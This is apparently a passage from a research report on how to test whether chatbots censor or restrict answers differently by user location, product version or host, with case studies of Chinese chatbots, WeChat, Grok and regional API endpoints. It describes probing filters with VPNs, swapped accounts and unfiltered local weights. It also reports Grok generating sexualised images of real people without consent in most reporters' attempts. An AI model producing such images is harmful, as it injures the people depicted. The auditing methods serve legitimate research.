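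The repeated attempts are necessary because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. One answer in five called his removal a normal rotation of officials, while the rest cited the official announcement and reports of an affair. If the chance of a "normal rotation" answer is one in five everywhere, a tester who asks once in each of two countries will get different kinds of answer 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), even though location has no effect. With 100 attempts per country, the shares of "normal rotation" answers will usually be within about 11 percentage points of each other.

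Alternating quickly between countries also requires at least two accounts, because a provider may flag an account that seems to jump from London to Paris within a minute. The two accounts might differ in some way the tester can't see. Swapping the accounts' countries halfway through the test keeps that difference from being mistaken for an effect of location.

### How a provider decides where a user is

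Most testers change their IP address, which shows roughly where a connection starts. A provider may have other signals, such as the user's registered phone number, the payment card's country, the national app store the app came from, the phone's GPS position and the browser's language. Ablove and colleagues found that Doubao sends the user's country and IP address to a server in China and that Qwen logs language preferences. Companies also collect such data for statistics, so this doesn't show that either service filters by location.

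If a rule depends on one signal of the user's country, such as a phone number, and the test changes a different one, such as location, the test finds no difference. *One App, Two Systems* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes the signals that three older services used. Twitter withheld posts according to where the user was at the time. LINE, a Japanese chat app, filtered keywords for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers but stopped if the user later linked a foreign number. WeChat, the Chinese chat app owned by Tencent, kept filtering accounts registered to mainland numbers even after the user linked a foreign one.

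### WeChat, where registration mattered more than location

Citizen Lab's early tests of WeChat show how easily a researcher can pick the wrong signal. The group repeatedly sent the name of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, in one-to-one chats:

| Date | Accounts | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | American | Chinese | Blocked |
| May 2013 | American | American | Delivered |
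| December 2013 | Chinese | Canadian | Blocked |
| June 2016 | Two Chinese | Canadian | Blocked |
| August 2016 | One Chinese, one American | Canadian | Delivered |

The two tests in May 2013 used the same account on different networks, and the results suggested that the filter depended on the network. By December, a Chinese account triggered the filter on a Canadian network, which that explanation didn't predict. In early 2014 the researchers could no longer trigger the block, even through a VPN in China and with a false GPS position. Tencent may have changed the rule, or WeChat may not have treated the VPN as a Chinese connection.

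The two tests in 2016 differ in both the month and the second account, so either could explain why the message got through in August. If the researchers had alternated between the two pairs of accounts on the same days, they could have told which it was.

The researchers also tested group chats, using 26,821 keywords extracted from other apps used in China and sent from Chinese accounts, and found 174 that triggered blocking. They concluded that WeChat filters keywords only for people who registered with a mainland number, wherever those people are. Four years later, Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) describes the same arrangement, in which accounts that began with a mainland number remain under WeChat's Chinese terms of service after the user links a foreign one.

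Citizen Lab also tested which websites WeChat's built-in browser would open, using a list of the million most popular sites. This time the researchers varied the account and the network separately, but they tried only three of the four possible combinations. The table shows what each combination would find under three possible rules:

| Combination | Rule depends on the account | Rule depends on the network | Either one is enough |
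|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian account, American network | Open | Open | Open |
| Chinese account, American network | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
| Chinese account, Chinese network | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Canadian account, Chinese network (not tested) | Open | Blocked | Blocked |

WeChat blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks but not for the Canadian account on the American network. This rules out a block that depends only on the network. However, the three combinations that Citizen Lab tried don't show whether the block depends only on the account or applies when either the account or the network is Chinese. Only a test of a Canadian account on a Chinese network could distinguish the two, and the group had found blocking in roughly that combination in May 2013.

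The network did make some difference. WeChat opened 24 sites without its usual warning page for both accounts on the American network, but not for the Chinese account on the Chinese network. So one app can use different signals for different restrictions, and a tester who finds the signal behind one can't assume it controls the others.

TheSite retesting used in the website test would work badly for chatbots because it can miss real differences in refusal rates. To remove sites that WeChat blocked only intermittently, the researchers retested every site on which the three combinations disagreed, up to three times, and dropped it once they agreed. The researchers preferred missing a real difference to reporting a false one. If a chatbot refuses a question 60% of the time in one country and 20% in another, one attempt in each country will give different results with probability 0.6 × 0.8 +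 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. The chance of disagreement in the first test and all three retests is 0.56⁴, about 10%, so the procedure would miss this 40-point difference about nine times out of ten. For chatbots, it is better to keep every attempt and compare the refusal rates.

Whether the GDPR applies to a foreign website depends on whether the user is in the European Union, so changing the network address comes closer to changing what matters under the law. A researcher can load a Canadian site through a French and a Canadian address at the same time and count the trackers on each visit. If the site's owner applied its GDPR changes worldwide, the two visits would look alike.

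### Chinese chatbots tested from outside the mainland

Ablove and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on Chinese chatbot services as foreign users experience them. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed these 240 queries into the websites of Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, with web search available and a new chat for every query. It repeated the full set five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 1,200 attempts per service. The researchers mainly used their institution's network, presumably in the United States.

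The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five attempts, and the stage at which most of its blocks occurred.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | During or after the answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | During or after the answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | During or after the answer (62%) |
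| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | On arrival (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | On arrival (89%) |

These counts overstate how strict the filters are for someone who asks only once. Baidu's chatbot blocked 78% of the 240 queries at least once, but only 42% of the 1,200 attempts (504). The two figures are 49% and 32% for Kimi, and 37% and 19% for DeepSeek. Most of the difference comes from the inconsistent output filters.

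Some blocks came during the web search. Kimi stopped 121 attempts after finding search results but before writing anything, and Baidu's chatbot did the same 69 times. Baidu's chatbot also stopped 38 attempts before returning any search results. Excluding queries it blocked on arrival, DeepSeek answered 88% of those for which it skipped the search and 22% of those for which it completed one. DeepSeek chose when to search and may have done so more often for sensitive questions, so searching may not have caused the difference. A test of location still has to record whether the chatbot searched, because the answer rates with and without a search can differ this much.

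Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions on arrival in both forms of Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when asked in English, but usually answered them in full in Chinese. If a tester wrote in English in Singapore and in Chinese in Taipei, Qwen would seem to have a different policy for each place.

Fewer refusals came from the models themselves. DeepSeek's model gave the same one-sentence apology 36 times, for instance when asked about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign. No model refused any question this way on all five attempts, and the average was three out of five. Researchers therefore need many more repetitions to compare two countries reliably on model refusals than on blocks on arrival.

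#### The check from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan

Between 19 and 24 February 2025, before the main study, the researchers tested each service from public wireless networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. They wanted to see whether some countries got a separate version of the website or a different list of blocked questions.

The researchers found little difference between the three locations in when the chatbots blocked questions or which servers they used. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao consistently blocked questions on arrival in all three. Baidu's chatbot varied more in the stage at which it blocked questions, but it stopped 14 queries before the search in every location. Kimi and Baidu's chatbot each used a single server address throughout, and DeepSeek used the same two. The exception was Doubao, which also used a server in Taiwan when the researchers were there.

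The reported comparison covers only blocks on arrival and blocks before the search, which in March made up about 8% of the blocks by Baidu's chatbot and 16% of Kimi's. It could therefore have missed a difference between countries in the filters applied to the model's answers. Those filters are inconsistent even in one place, so detecting such a difference would take many attempts per question.

More importantly, none of the three places is in mainland China or requires chatbots to avoid the subject of Tiananmen, so the companies had little legal reason to treat them differently. The check is good evidence that the services applied the same blocks on arrival to users in several foreign markets. It can't show whether users in Shanghai get the same treatment, because nobody in the test was in Shanghai or appeared to be.

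For some questions, though, the foreign data are nearly enough to show how the services treat mainland users. In March, every service except Baidu's blocked the Chinese-language question about Tiananmen on every attempt. Mainland users can't be blocked more often than that, and it would be strange if the companies were more permissive at home. The companies probably apply the full domestic restriction on such questions to foreigners too, so even a test that included Shanghai would probably find no difference. It remains uncertain whether mainland users are blocked more often on questions that foreigners can get answered, such as the many that Doubao let through.

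As the WeChat case shows, a test that included the mainland would need both mainland and foreign accounts, each used on both mainland and foreign networks. If the researchers took the same accounts from Singapore to Seoul and Taipei, their check could not have detected a rule tied to registration. Ablove and colleagues report that many Chinese chatbots accept only phone numbers from certain countries, sometimes only mainland numbers, which are linked to people's identity cards. Each sensitive query from such an account would be traceable to a named person, so researchers have to consider that person's safety as well as the test's design.

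Search results might differ between countries. Seven of the 33 web domains that the services returned most often, including those of Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, are inaccessible in mainland China because of the Great Firewall, the national system of website blocking. A company could remove those links for mainland users, and the model would then write its answer from different material.

### Grok's worldwide and local restrictions

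In Grok's case, the company itself announced a rule based on location. In early January 2026, X users were using Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to the chatbot, and on 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. Two days later California announced its own investigation, and that evening X announced new restrictions.

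The announcement had two main parts. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that X had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users including paying subscribers. The second part, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, was a location-based block on generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". It covered both the Grok account and Grok inside X. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found the combination confusing, and it is hard to tell what the local block added to the worldwide one. The wording suggests that the worldwide block applied to editing existing photographs and the local one to creating new images.

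Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok previously fulfilled 80% of requests for images of this kind. The worldwide restriction reduces this to 30%, and the local block reduces it to 5% in Britain. A tester who then compares Britain with a country that has no local block finds a difference of 25 percentage points. But the rate in Britain has fallen by 75 points, and the comparison leaves out the 50-point fall that happened in both countries. A difference-in-differences estimate, which also uses measurements from before the announcement, still leaves it out, since (5 − 80) − (30 − 80) is also −25.

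A before-and-after measurement in Britain would show the whole fall of 75 points, but not how much of it British law caused. X announced the worldwide restriction while it faced regulators on several continents and widespread public anger. British law may have contributed, and so may the Californian investigation, the bans in Asia or the fear of losing advertisers. The local block is easier to connect with law, because X defined it by what is illegal in each place.

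#### What reporters found

Journalists began testing the restrictions at once. The Associated Press found on 15 January that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website and app. A free account in California could also still produce pictures of people in bikinis. That test covered only one location, so it could not show whether the local block worked.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a larger test by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person hadn't consented. Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts on 14–16 January and in 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time.

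The reporters were in two countries with different laws, but the published figures combine the results from both, so we can't tell whether British users faced more refusals. Even if the 98 attempts were split equally between the countries, a difference smaller than about 17 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The fall from 82% to 67% between the two rounds is weak evidence that xAI changed anything, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

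One of the reporters was in London and got images of a male colleague in a bikini after telling Grok that the colleague would hate it. The location block therefore didn't stop every such request from Britain. The block may still have worked as intended, because X described it as covering only Grok on X, and the reporters may have used Grok's own website or app.

CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) comes closest to a proper test of the effect of location. On 26 January, CBS asked Grok to put a consenting reporter in a transparent bikini. It made the request from a device in Britain, first on its ordinary connection and then through a VPN that made it appear to be in Belgium and in the United States. Grok complied in all three cases, and CBS found that the tool worked both in the standalone app and for verified users of X.

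The VPN changed only the network address. If X identifies a user's country by phone number or app store, all three requests may have appeared to come from Britain. The request over the ordinary connection is more informative, because every signal from the device probably pointed to Britain and Grok still made the image. Either the block wasn't working for that request, or X didn't count the request as illegal in Britain. X hadn't published a list of where its block applied, so a tester couldn't know where to expect a difference. The reporter's consent also complicates the result, because the English offences concern images made or shared without consent. Grok, however, had no confirmation that the person had agreed.

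Testers also have to separate the company's restrictions from the state's. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users in both countries could still reach Grok after the governments ordered it blocked. A user in Kuala Lumpur could face a government block on the connection and, after getting past it, X's own location block on certain images. A failed connection is evidence of the government block, and a tester who records it as a refusal by Grok would attribute the state's action to the company.

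#### Laws that cover one version of the product

The legal position differs between Grok on X and Grok as a separate app. An EU spokesperson told CBS that the European Commission was investigating only Grok's integration into X, because the Digital Services Act regulates designated platforms and the standalone app hasn't been designated. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) has also pointed to limits in how the Online Safety Act applies to AI chatbots.

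Researchers could therefore compare, within a single country, a version of the chatbot that a law covers with one that it doesn't. AI Forensics found that the standalone Grok produced much more explicit images than the version on X. Regulation may have restrained the version on X, but the company also had a commercial reason to restrict that version first, because images on X were far more visible to the public and to advertisers. A researcher would need to check whether the difference between the two versions was larger in the European Union than in a country without a similar law.

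A newer restriction would be easier to test by location. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, has introduced measures that stop users in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the standalone chatbot. The restriction applies to one country, one product and one kind of content, so a tester knows where to look for a difference. Testers could send requests from a British account on an Irish network, and from an Irish account on a British one, to see whether the company applies the restriction by account or by network location.

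Even a clear difference between Britain and Ireland would not show how much of it the law required. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding that X had broken the law. A company under investigation may restrict more than the law requires, and the difference between the two countries would include any extra restrictions.

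## Domestic and international versions from one developer

Some developers run one service for users at home and another for users abroad. A tester can then choose a version without guessing how the company determines a user's location. As in tests from two locations, the developer stays the same while the serving jurisdiction changes. But this comparison can also detect restrictions the company trained into its domestic model.

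Comparing a developer's domestic and international versions can show the effect of regulation only if the versions are otherwise alike. If they run different models, a difference in their answers may have nothing to do with law. A researcher therefore first has to find out who operates each version, which model it runs, what its terms forbid and who can open an account. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all offer domestic and international versions, but only Alibaba's documentation comes close to showing that both run the same model.

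### ByteDance's Doubao and Dola

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, offers Doubao in China and a chatbot called Dola, formerly Cici, abroad. Dola had more than 10 million daily users by the end of 2025, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance’s Overseas AI Assistant Dola Surpasses 10 Million Daily Active Users* (2025). Apple App Store's *Dola* lists the developer as SPRING(SG)PTE.LTD., apparently a Singapore company. ByteDance's *Privacy Policy* for the website of Seed, its AI research group, identifies the company behind the "Doubao Team" as Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology.

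It isn't established which model Dola runs on, or which models Cici ran on before it. According to the App Store listing, "everything you love stays the same" under the new name, but that could be true even if ByteDance had replaced the model. If Dola used a model from an American company, comparing it with Doubao would mean comparing models from two home countries, even though both apps are ByteDance's. The models would differ in developer, training data and post-training as well as serving jurisdiction.

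Access is also a problem. JadeGate's *Chinese LLM API Authentication* (2026), a commercial guide whose claims need checking, reports that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform, required a Chinese phone number and identity card when registration was attempted from the United States in March 2026. The guide suggests reaching ByteDance's Seed 2.0 models through outside gateways such as OpenRouter, but this would not test Doubao or Dola as their users get them. A foreign researcher comparing the two products has to use the consumer apps, where ByteDance can change the model or the system prompt without notice. Until someone shows that Doubao and Dola share a model, differences between them are poor evidence of the effects of regulation.

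### Moonshot's Chinese and international services

Moonshot AI separates its users by contract, with two versions of its *Terms of Service* (2026) on kimi.com. One covers only users in mainland China, directs everyone else to kimi.ai, and requires registration by phone number or real name. This version is a contract with Beijing Moonshot Technology under mainland Chinese law, and it includes bans on political content.

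The other version, dated 21 January 2026, is a contract with Moonshot AI PTE. LTD., a company registered in Singapore. It lets people use Kimi without an account. It forbids using Kimi for terrorism, fraud, child exploitation or deception meant to influence public opinion, but does not ban criticising a state or its leaders. However, it requires users to obey the law wherever Moonshot provides the service, which on a strict reading could include Chinese law. Both versions appeared on the same site, so a study that names only "Kimi" does not show which company's service was tested.

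Terms of service show what a company reserves the right to punish. The model may still answer a question that the terms forbid, or refuse one that they allow, so a difference between the two versions' terms is a reason to test the models but doesn't show how they behave.

The Chinese terms also reflect more than one law. They include time-management rules for "anthropomorphic" services, in which the chatbot behaves like a person, and a mode for minors that filters output further. If the domestic Kimi is more guarded in an emotional conversation, those rules are more likely to be the cause than the Interim Measures.

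Moonshot AI's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) confirms that the Beijing company holds the Chinese registration. Its generative AI filing dates from 3 November 2023, and the notice, last updated in July 2026, lists no later generative AI filing. Moonshot has released several generations of models since then, so a researcher can't tell from the filing number which version is running.

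Moonshot AI offers programmatic access through two platforms. It directs developers to platform.kimi.com in *Kimi API Introduction*, on its Chinese help site, and international developers to platform.moonshot.ai. JadeGate was able to register on the international platform with an email address or phone number and pay by credit card. Both help pages say the service runs on Moonshot's own language models, but that doesn't show that the platforms serve the same version. A researcher would have to find the same dated model on both platforms.

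These platforms are still a better place to test than the chatbot's website. The January terms forbid automated use of the consumer service without written permission and forbid sending similar requests in large numbers, both of which a proper comparison requires.

### Alibaba Cloud's regional endpoints

Alibaba Cloud sells access to the Qwen models through its Model Studio platform. Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* lists six regions: Beijing, Singapore, Virginia, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong. Each has its own endpoint and list of models, and an access key for one region doesn't work in another. LiteLLM is a tool that connects software to many providers, and its documentation page *QwenCloud and Qianwen AI Platform (Qwen models)* uses the name QwenCloud for the international service and Qianwen AI Platform for the mainland one.

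Alibaba Cloud's *Make your first API call to Qwen* (2026) says that customers must verify their identity to use the Beijing region but not Singapore or Virginia. The same account can activate the service in any of the three, so a researcher who passes the check can call Beijing and Singapore from one computer under one name. This removes differences between accounts, but the Beijing endpoint might treat a foreign customer differently from a company in Shanghai. The researcher should therefore repeat some of the test with a mainland customer's account.

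Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.7-Plus is the most promising match. The company lists the model for both Beijing and Singapore and describes the short name *qwen3.7-plus* as functionally equivalent to the dated version *qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26*. A tester can therefore request the same dated version in both regions, though this doesn't guarantee that both run the same weights.

The date matters because Alibaba reassigns its short model names to newer versions. In December 2025, Alibaba Cloud listed "qwen-plus" in Singapore as having the capabilities of the 28 July 2025 version. By August 2026, its *qwen-plus* page listed the 1 December 2025 version. If one region switched a week before the other, a tester who requested "qwen-plus" in both regions that week would be comparing two different models and might attribute the difference to Chinese law.

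Models can also have different tools in different regions. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-plus-us* describes an American variant without web search, although qwen-plus supports web search in Beijing. This difference alone may lead the Beijing and Virginia models to give different answers about recent events.

#### Where the computers are

It is tempting to treat an endpoint's location as its serving jurisdiction. Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026) shows why this can mislead. These were the choices in January 2026:

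| Mode | Where Alibaba stores the data | Where the model may run |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Beijing | Mainland China only |
| International | Singapore | Anywhere except mainland China |
| United States | Virginia | United States only |
| Global | Virginia | Anywhere |

A request sent to Singapore may run on a computer in another country, but that doesn't make the answer subject to that country's content rules. Customers choose where to process data mainly for speed, cost and compliance with data protection law. China's Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the computers are.

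Researchers can use Alibaba's current regions to check whether the place of processing affects the answers. Customers in Frankfurt can choose between processing in the European Union and processing worldwide. The two options share an access point and differ only in where the model may run. If their answers don't differ, the location of the computers is unlikely to explain a difference between answers from Beijing and Singapore.

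Hong Kong is another useful comparison because it is part of China but outside the mainland, where the Interim Measures apply. If the Hong Kong endpoint's answers resembled Singapore's, that would be consistent with mainland rules having an effect. If they resembled Beijing's, the company might be responding to wider political pressure or to Hong Kong's own security laws.

### OpenAI's localised versions of ChatGPT

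The American company OpenAI may soon provide a different kind of pair of versions. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes how it would adapt ChatGPT to individual countries. It was already testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but OpenAI promises that it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI will state in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also mark any information it adds.

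The same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), on the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI was building a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI group chaired by the UAE president's brother. OpenAI planned to post-train an existing model to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with restrictions on content. Someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer.

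That political line is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise about facts. But OpenAI's promises about facts and notices cover products it provides directly to consumers, and a chatbot for government staff may not count as one. If it doesn't, the most politically adjusted version could be the one without notices.

Both versions would operate in the UAE under Emirati law, so differences between them would mostly reflect what the government requested as a customer. To estimate the law's effect on the public product, a researcher should compare the global ChatGPT in the UAE with the same version in another country.

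#### Checking the notices against measured differences

The notices would give auditors something that no Chinese service in these comparisons offers, which is the company's own account of which omissions the law caused. An auditor could send the same questions from the UAE and from Canada, several times each, and sort the results like this:

| | Answers differ between the countries | Answers are the same |
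|---|---|---|
| **The UAE answer has a legal notice** | The measurement agrees with the company's explanation | The company may have removed the content in both countries, or the notice may be wrong |
| **No notice** | The company may have failed to label a legal omission, or the cause may be search results, another model version or chance | No sign of a legal effect, unless the company has adopted the rule as its own policy everywhere |

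Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT consistently answers 20 questions in Canada that it refuses in the UAE, and that 14 of the refusals include a notice. The auditor can check those 14 against the law OpenAI names. For the other six, OpenAI has either broken its promise or restricted the answers for a reason other than law.

Notices could also reveal a rule that the company applies worldwide, which comparisons between locations can't detect. If OpenAI removed a passage everywhere because of one country's law, its promise would require a notice in Canada too. But a company can avoid giving notice by describing the restriction as its own policy. It can also blame the law for a restriction it wanted anyway. The notices are therefore evidence of how the company explains its behaviour, and auditors still need to measure the behaviour itself. Graders should see the answers without the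 notices, since a notice shows which country an answer came from.

tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that eligible organisations can have ChatGPT process their requests on computers inside the UAE. This option changes where data is processed, and its announced terms don't involve any content rules. It supports only GPT-5.2, not the newer GPT-5.6 family, so anyone who compared it with the standard service elsewhere could easily mistake a difference between an older and a newer model for an effect of Emirati law.

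### How to compare two endpoints

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of one developer's domestic and international endpoints. Screenshots of one endpoint refusing a question that the other answers can't replace one, because people pick striking examples and rarely record the model version or settings. A controlled test wouldn't be hard to run, and Alibaba's Beijing and Singapore endpoints show what it would involve.

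The tester requests the same dated version, such as qwen3.7-plus-2026-05-26, from both regions. To check that the two models match, the tester first sends harmless prompts, such as questions about cooking, with the temperature (which controls randomness) set to zero. Identical weights should then give nearly identical answers. If the answers differ a lot, the regions probably use different weights or different hidden instructions.

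All settings should match across the two endpoints, including the maximum answer length and whether the model reasons before replying. Web search should be off. The tester should supply the same short system prompt to both endpoints, because a provider may insert its own if the field is empty. Alibaba Cloud also offers an optional guardrail that customers switch on with a line in the request, and it must be either on for both endpoints or off for both.

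Half of the prompts should cover topics that Chinese rules restrict, and half should cover unrestricted topics as a placebo. The tester fixes the list of prompts and the definition of a refusal before seeing any answers. The tester then sends each prompt to both endpoints at about the same time, in random order, and repeats this several times over several days.

Error codes need as much attention as the answers. According to Qianwen AI Platform's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, the mainland service automatically screens prompts and generated text. If it blocks something, it returns error 400 with the code "data_inspection_failed" instead of an answer. In 2024, Alibaba Cloud listed the same kind of error on its international site, so a filter alone isn't evidence of mainland rules. The error message can specify whether the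 problem was in the input or the output, which shows whether the filter acted before or after the model wrote its answer. The tester should count these errors as hard blocks and separate them from timeouts and rate limits. Many scripts discard failed requests, which would remove the blocked prompts from the results.

#### A worked example

The following results are invented. A tester sends 200 politically sensitive prompts to both endpoints, once each:

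| | International refuses | International answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic refuses** | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| **Domestic answers** | 6 | 140 | 146 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The domestic endpoint refuses 27% of the 200 prompts and the international one 15%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap comes entirely from the 36 prompts that one endpoint refuses and the other answers.

McNemar's test uses those 36. If the endpoints were equally strict, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the tester would expect a split of about 18 to 18. The actual split is 30 to 6, so the statistic is

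$$\frac{(30-6)^2}{30+6}=\frac{576}{36}=16$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 14,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 6 to 18 points. Using the same prompts for both versions strengthens the result considerably. If the tester had treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the equivalent test statistic would be only 8.7.

Suppose the domestic endpoint alone refuses 9 of 200 placebo prompts and the international one alone refuses 3, a gap of 3 points. Subtracting this from the original 12-point gap leaves 9 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 16. This estimate is less certain than the original gap because it includes the random error in both measurements.

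The error codes can show where the difference comes from. Suppose 21 of the 30 domestic-only refusals were hard blocks and the domestic model wrote the other 9, while the international model wrote all 6 of the international-only refusals. The two models then behave almost alike, and the domestic filter accounts for most of the gap. If a script had discarded the 21 blocks as failed requests, the gap would have shrunk to less than 2 points, and the tester would probably have reported no difference.

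If the tester sent every prompt five times, got the same results each time and entered all 1,000 pairs in the formula, the statistic would rise from 16 to 80, even though the test would still include only 200 different questions. It is better to calculate each prompt's refusal rate at each endpoint, take the difference, and then average the differences over the prompts. The uncertainty should be estimated from how much those 200 differences vary.

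#### What the gap would still include

Even a well-measured gap of 9 points would combine the effect of the Interim Measures with the effects of every other legal difference between the two markets, such as China's newer rules for human-like chatbots and Singapore's own content laws.

The endpoints also have different customers. Alibaba may filter more strictly in Beijing because its business customers there expect it to, or more loosely in Singapore because foreign developers would otherwise choose a competitor. Placebo prompts are unlikely to remove all of this difference, since customers probably care most about filtering on political topics. Some of the demand for filtering in China may come from the law, since a Chinese company that builds a chatbot on Qwen has its own legal duties.

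Both endpoints refuse 24 of the prompts. Some of these may be requests that any developer would decline. Others may be questions about Tiananmen or Xi Jinping that Alibaba trained its model to refuse for the Chinese market, in which case users of the Singapore endpoint get the same refusal. Those refusals could be the strongest effects of Chinese law in the test, but they don't contribute to the 12-point gap.

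## The same model weights run by different hosts

When both of a developer's endpoints refuse a question, the refusal may come from the weights or from a filter that the developer applies everywhere. If the developer has published the weights, a researcher can find out which by running them on a private server with no filter and no system prompt. Comparing the results with the developer's own service suggests where the restriction sits:

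| Private copy | Developer's service | Likely location of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Refuses | The weights, though the service may have a filter too |
| Answers | Refuses | The serving layer |
| Refuses | Answers | The weights, with a system prompt or newer version that lifts it in the service |
| Answers | Answers | No restriction on this question |

The second and third rows are reliable only if the tester knows which weights the service runs, and developers don't always disclose this.

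Who encounters a restriction depends on whether it is in the chat service or in the model. A company in Berlin that runs a Chinese model on its own computers avoids the blocks that Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese chat services, but it still gets any restrictions the developer trained into the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B

An early study of this kind, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), tested the published weights of DeepSeek-R1. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on many questions about Chinese politics it skipped the reasoning and gave either a stock passage praising China or a short refusal. The study counted both as censorship.

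They wanted a large set of questions that R1 censors and other models don't, and built it in four steps:

1. They took 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, from an archive kept by the news site China Digital Times, and derived 96 sensitive categories from the site's material.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these categories and searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for questions that people had asked.
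3. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those it censored, which left about 10,030.

An older public collection of 1,156 prompts about the Chinese Communist Party shows why the third step matters. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them, because many were requests for something harmful, such as help with hacking. A comparison based on that collection would have shown much less difference between Chinese and American models.

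The fourth step guarantees that R1's censorship rate on the 10,030 prompts is 100%. A separate test is more informative about how often R1 censors. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories and put all 2,880 to R1. It censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The Great Leap Forward had one of the lowest rates, 67%. If no category was lower, R1 censored at least 95% of the questions overall.

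In the main set, 97.3% of these replies were stock passages and only 2.7%, about 270, were explicit refusals. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. A researcher who counted only refusal phrases would have concluded that R1 answered nearly everything.

The restriction also depended on the form and language of the request. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers had it summarise or translate sensitive articles, though a simple keyword filter would probably have blocked those requests. When they translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. This suggests that R1 learned the behaviour from examples of questions and answers, mostly in Chinese and English.

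Other Chinese models censored far fewer of the same prompts. DeepSeek-V3, tested through Microsoft's Azure cloud, censored 13.4%. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so a lack of training text about these subjects can't explain most of the gap. Training that only R1 received is a better explanation, unless Azure changed V3's answers. The prompts were selected because R1 had censored them, which exaggerates the gap, but R1's results on the 2,880 unselected questions suggest that it is still large.

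Alibaba's QwQ-32B explicitly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it locally. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's official website, although they give no figures for it. Alibaba therefore seems to have put most of QwQ's restrictions in the serving layer, while DeepSeek trained R1's into the weights. The comparable figure for R1 is about 270 explicit refusals. QwQ's count excludes any slanted answers it may have given.

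In one of the 13, QwQ's visible reasoning covered the 1989 protests, the declaration of martial law and the deaths, then ended with the conclusion that the subject was too sensitive to summarise. The refusal was clearly not due to missing knowledge.

### Newer DeepSeek and Kimi weights

Later tests of Chinese model weights have mostly measured political slant. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that 12% of V3.1's Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. The weights ran locally, so the article reasonably concludes that the pattern comes from the model rather than a filter.

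In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. The Chinese figure is about the same as that for R1-0528, a later version of R1. It can't be compared with the 12% for V3.1 because CAISI expanded its question set between the two evaluations.

#### China-critical claims in InfoOps Bench

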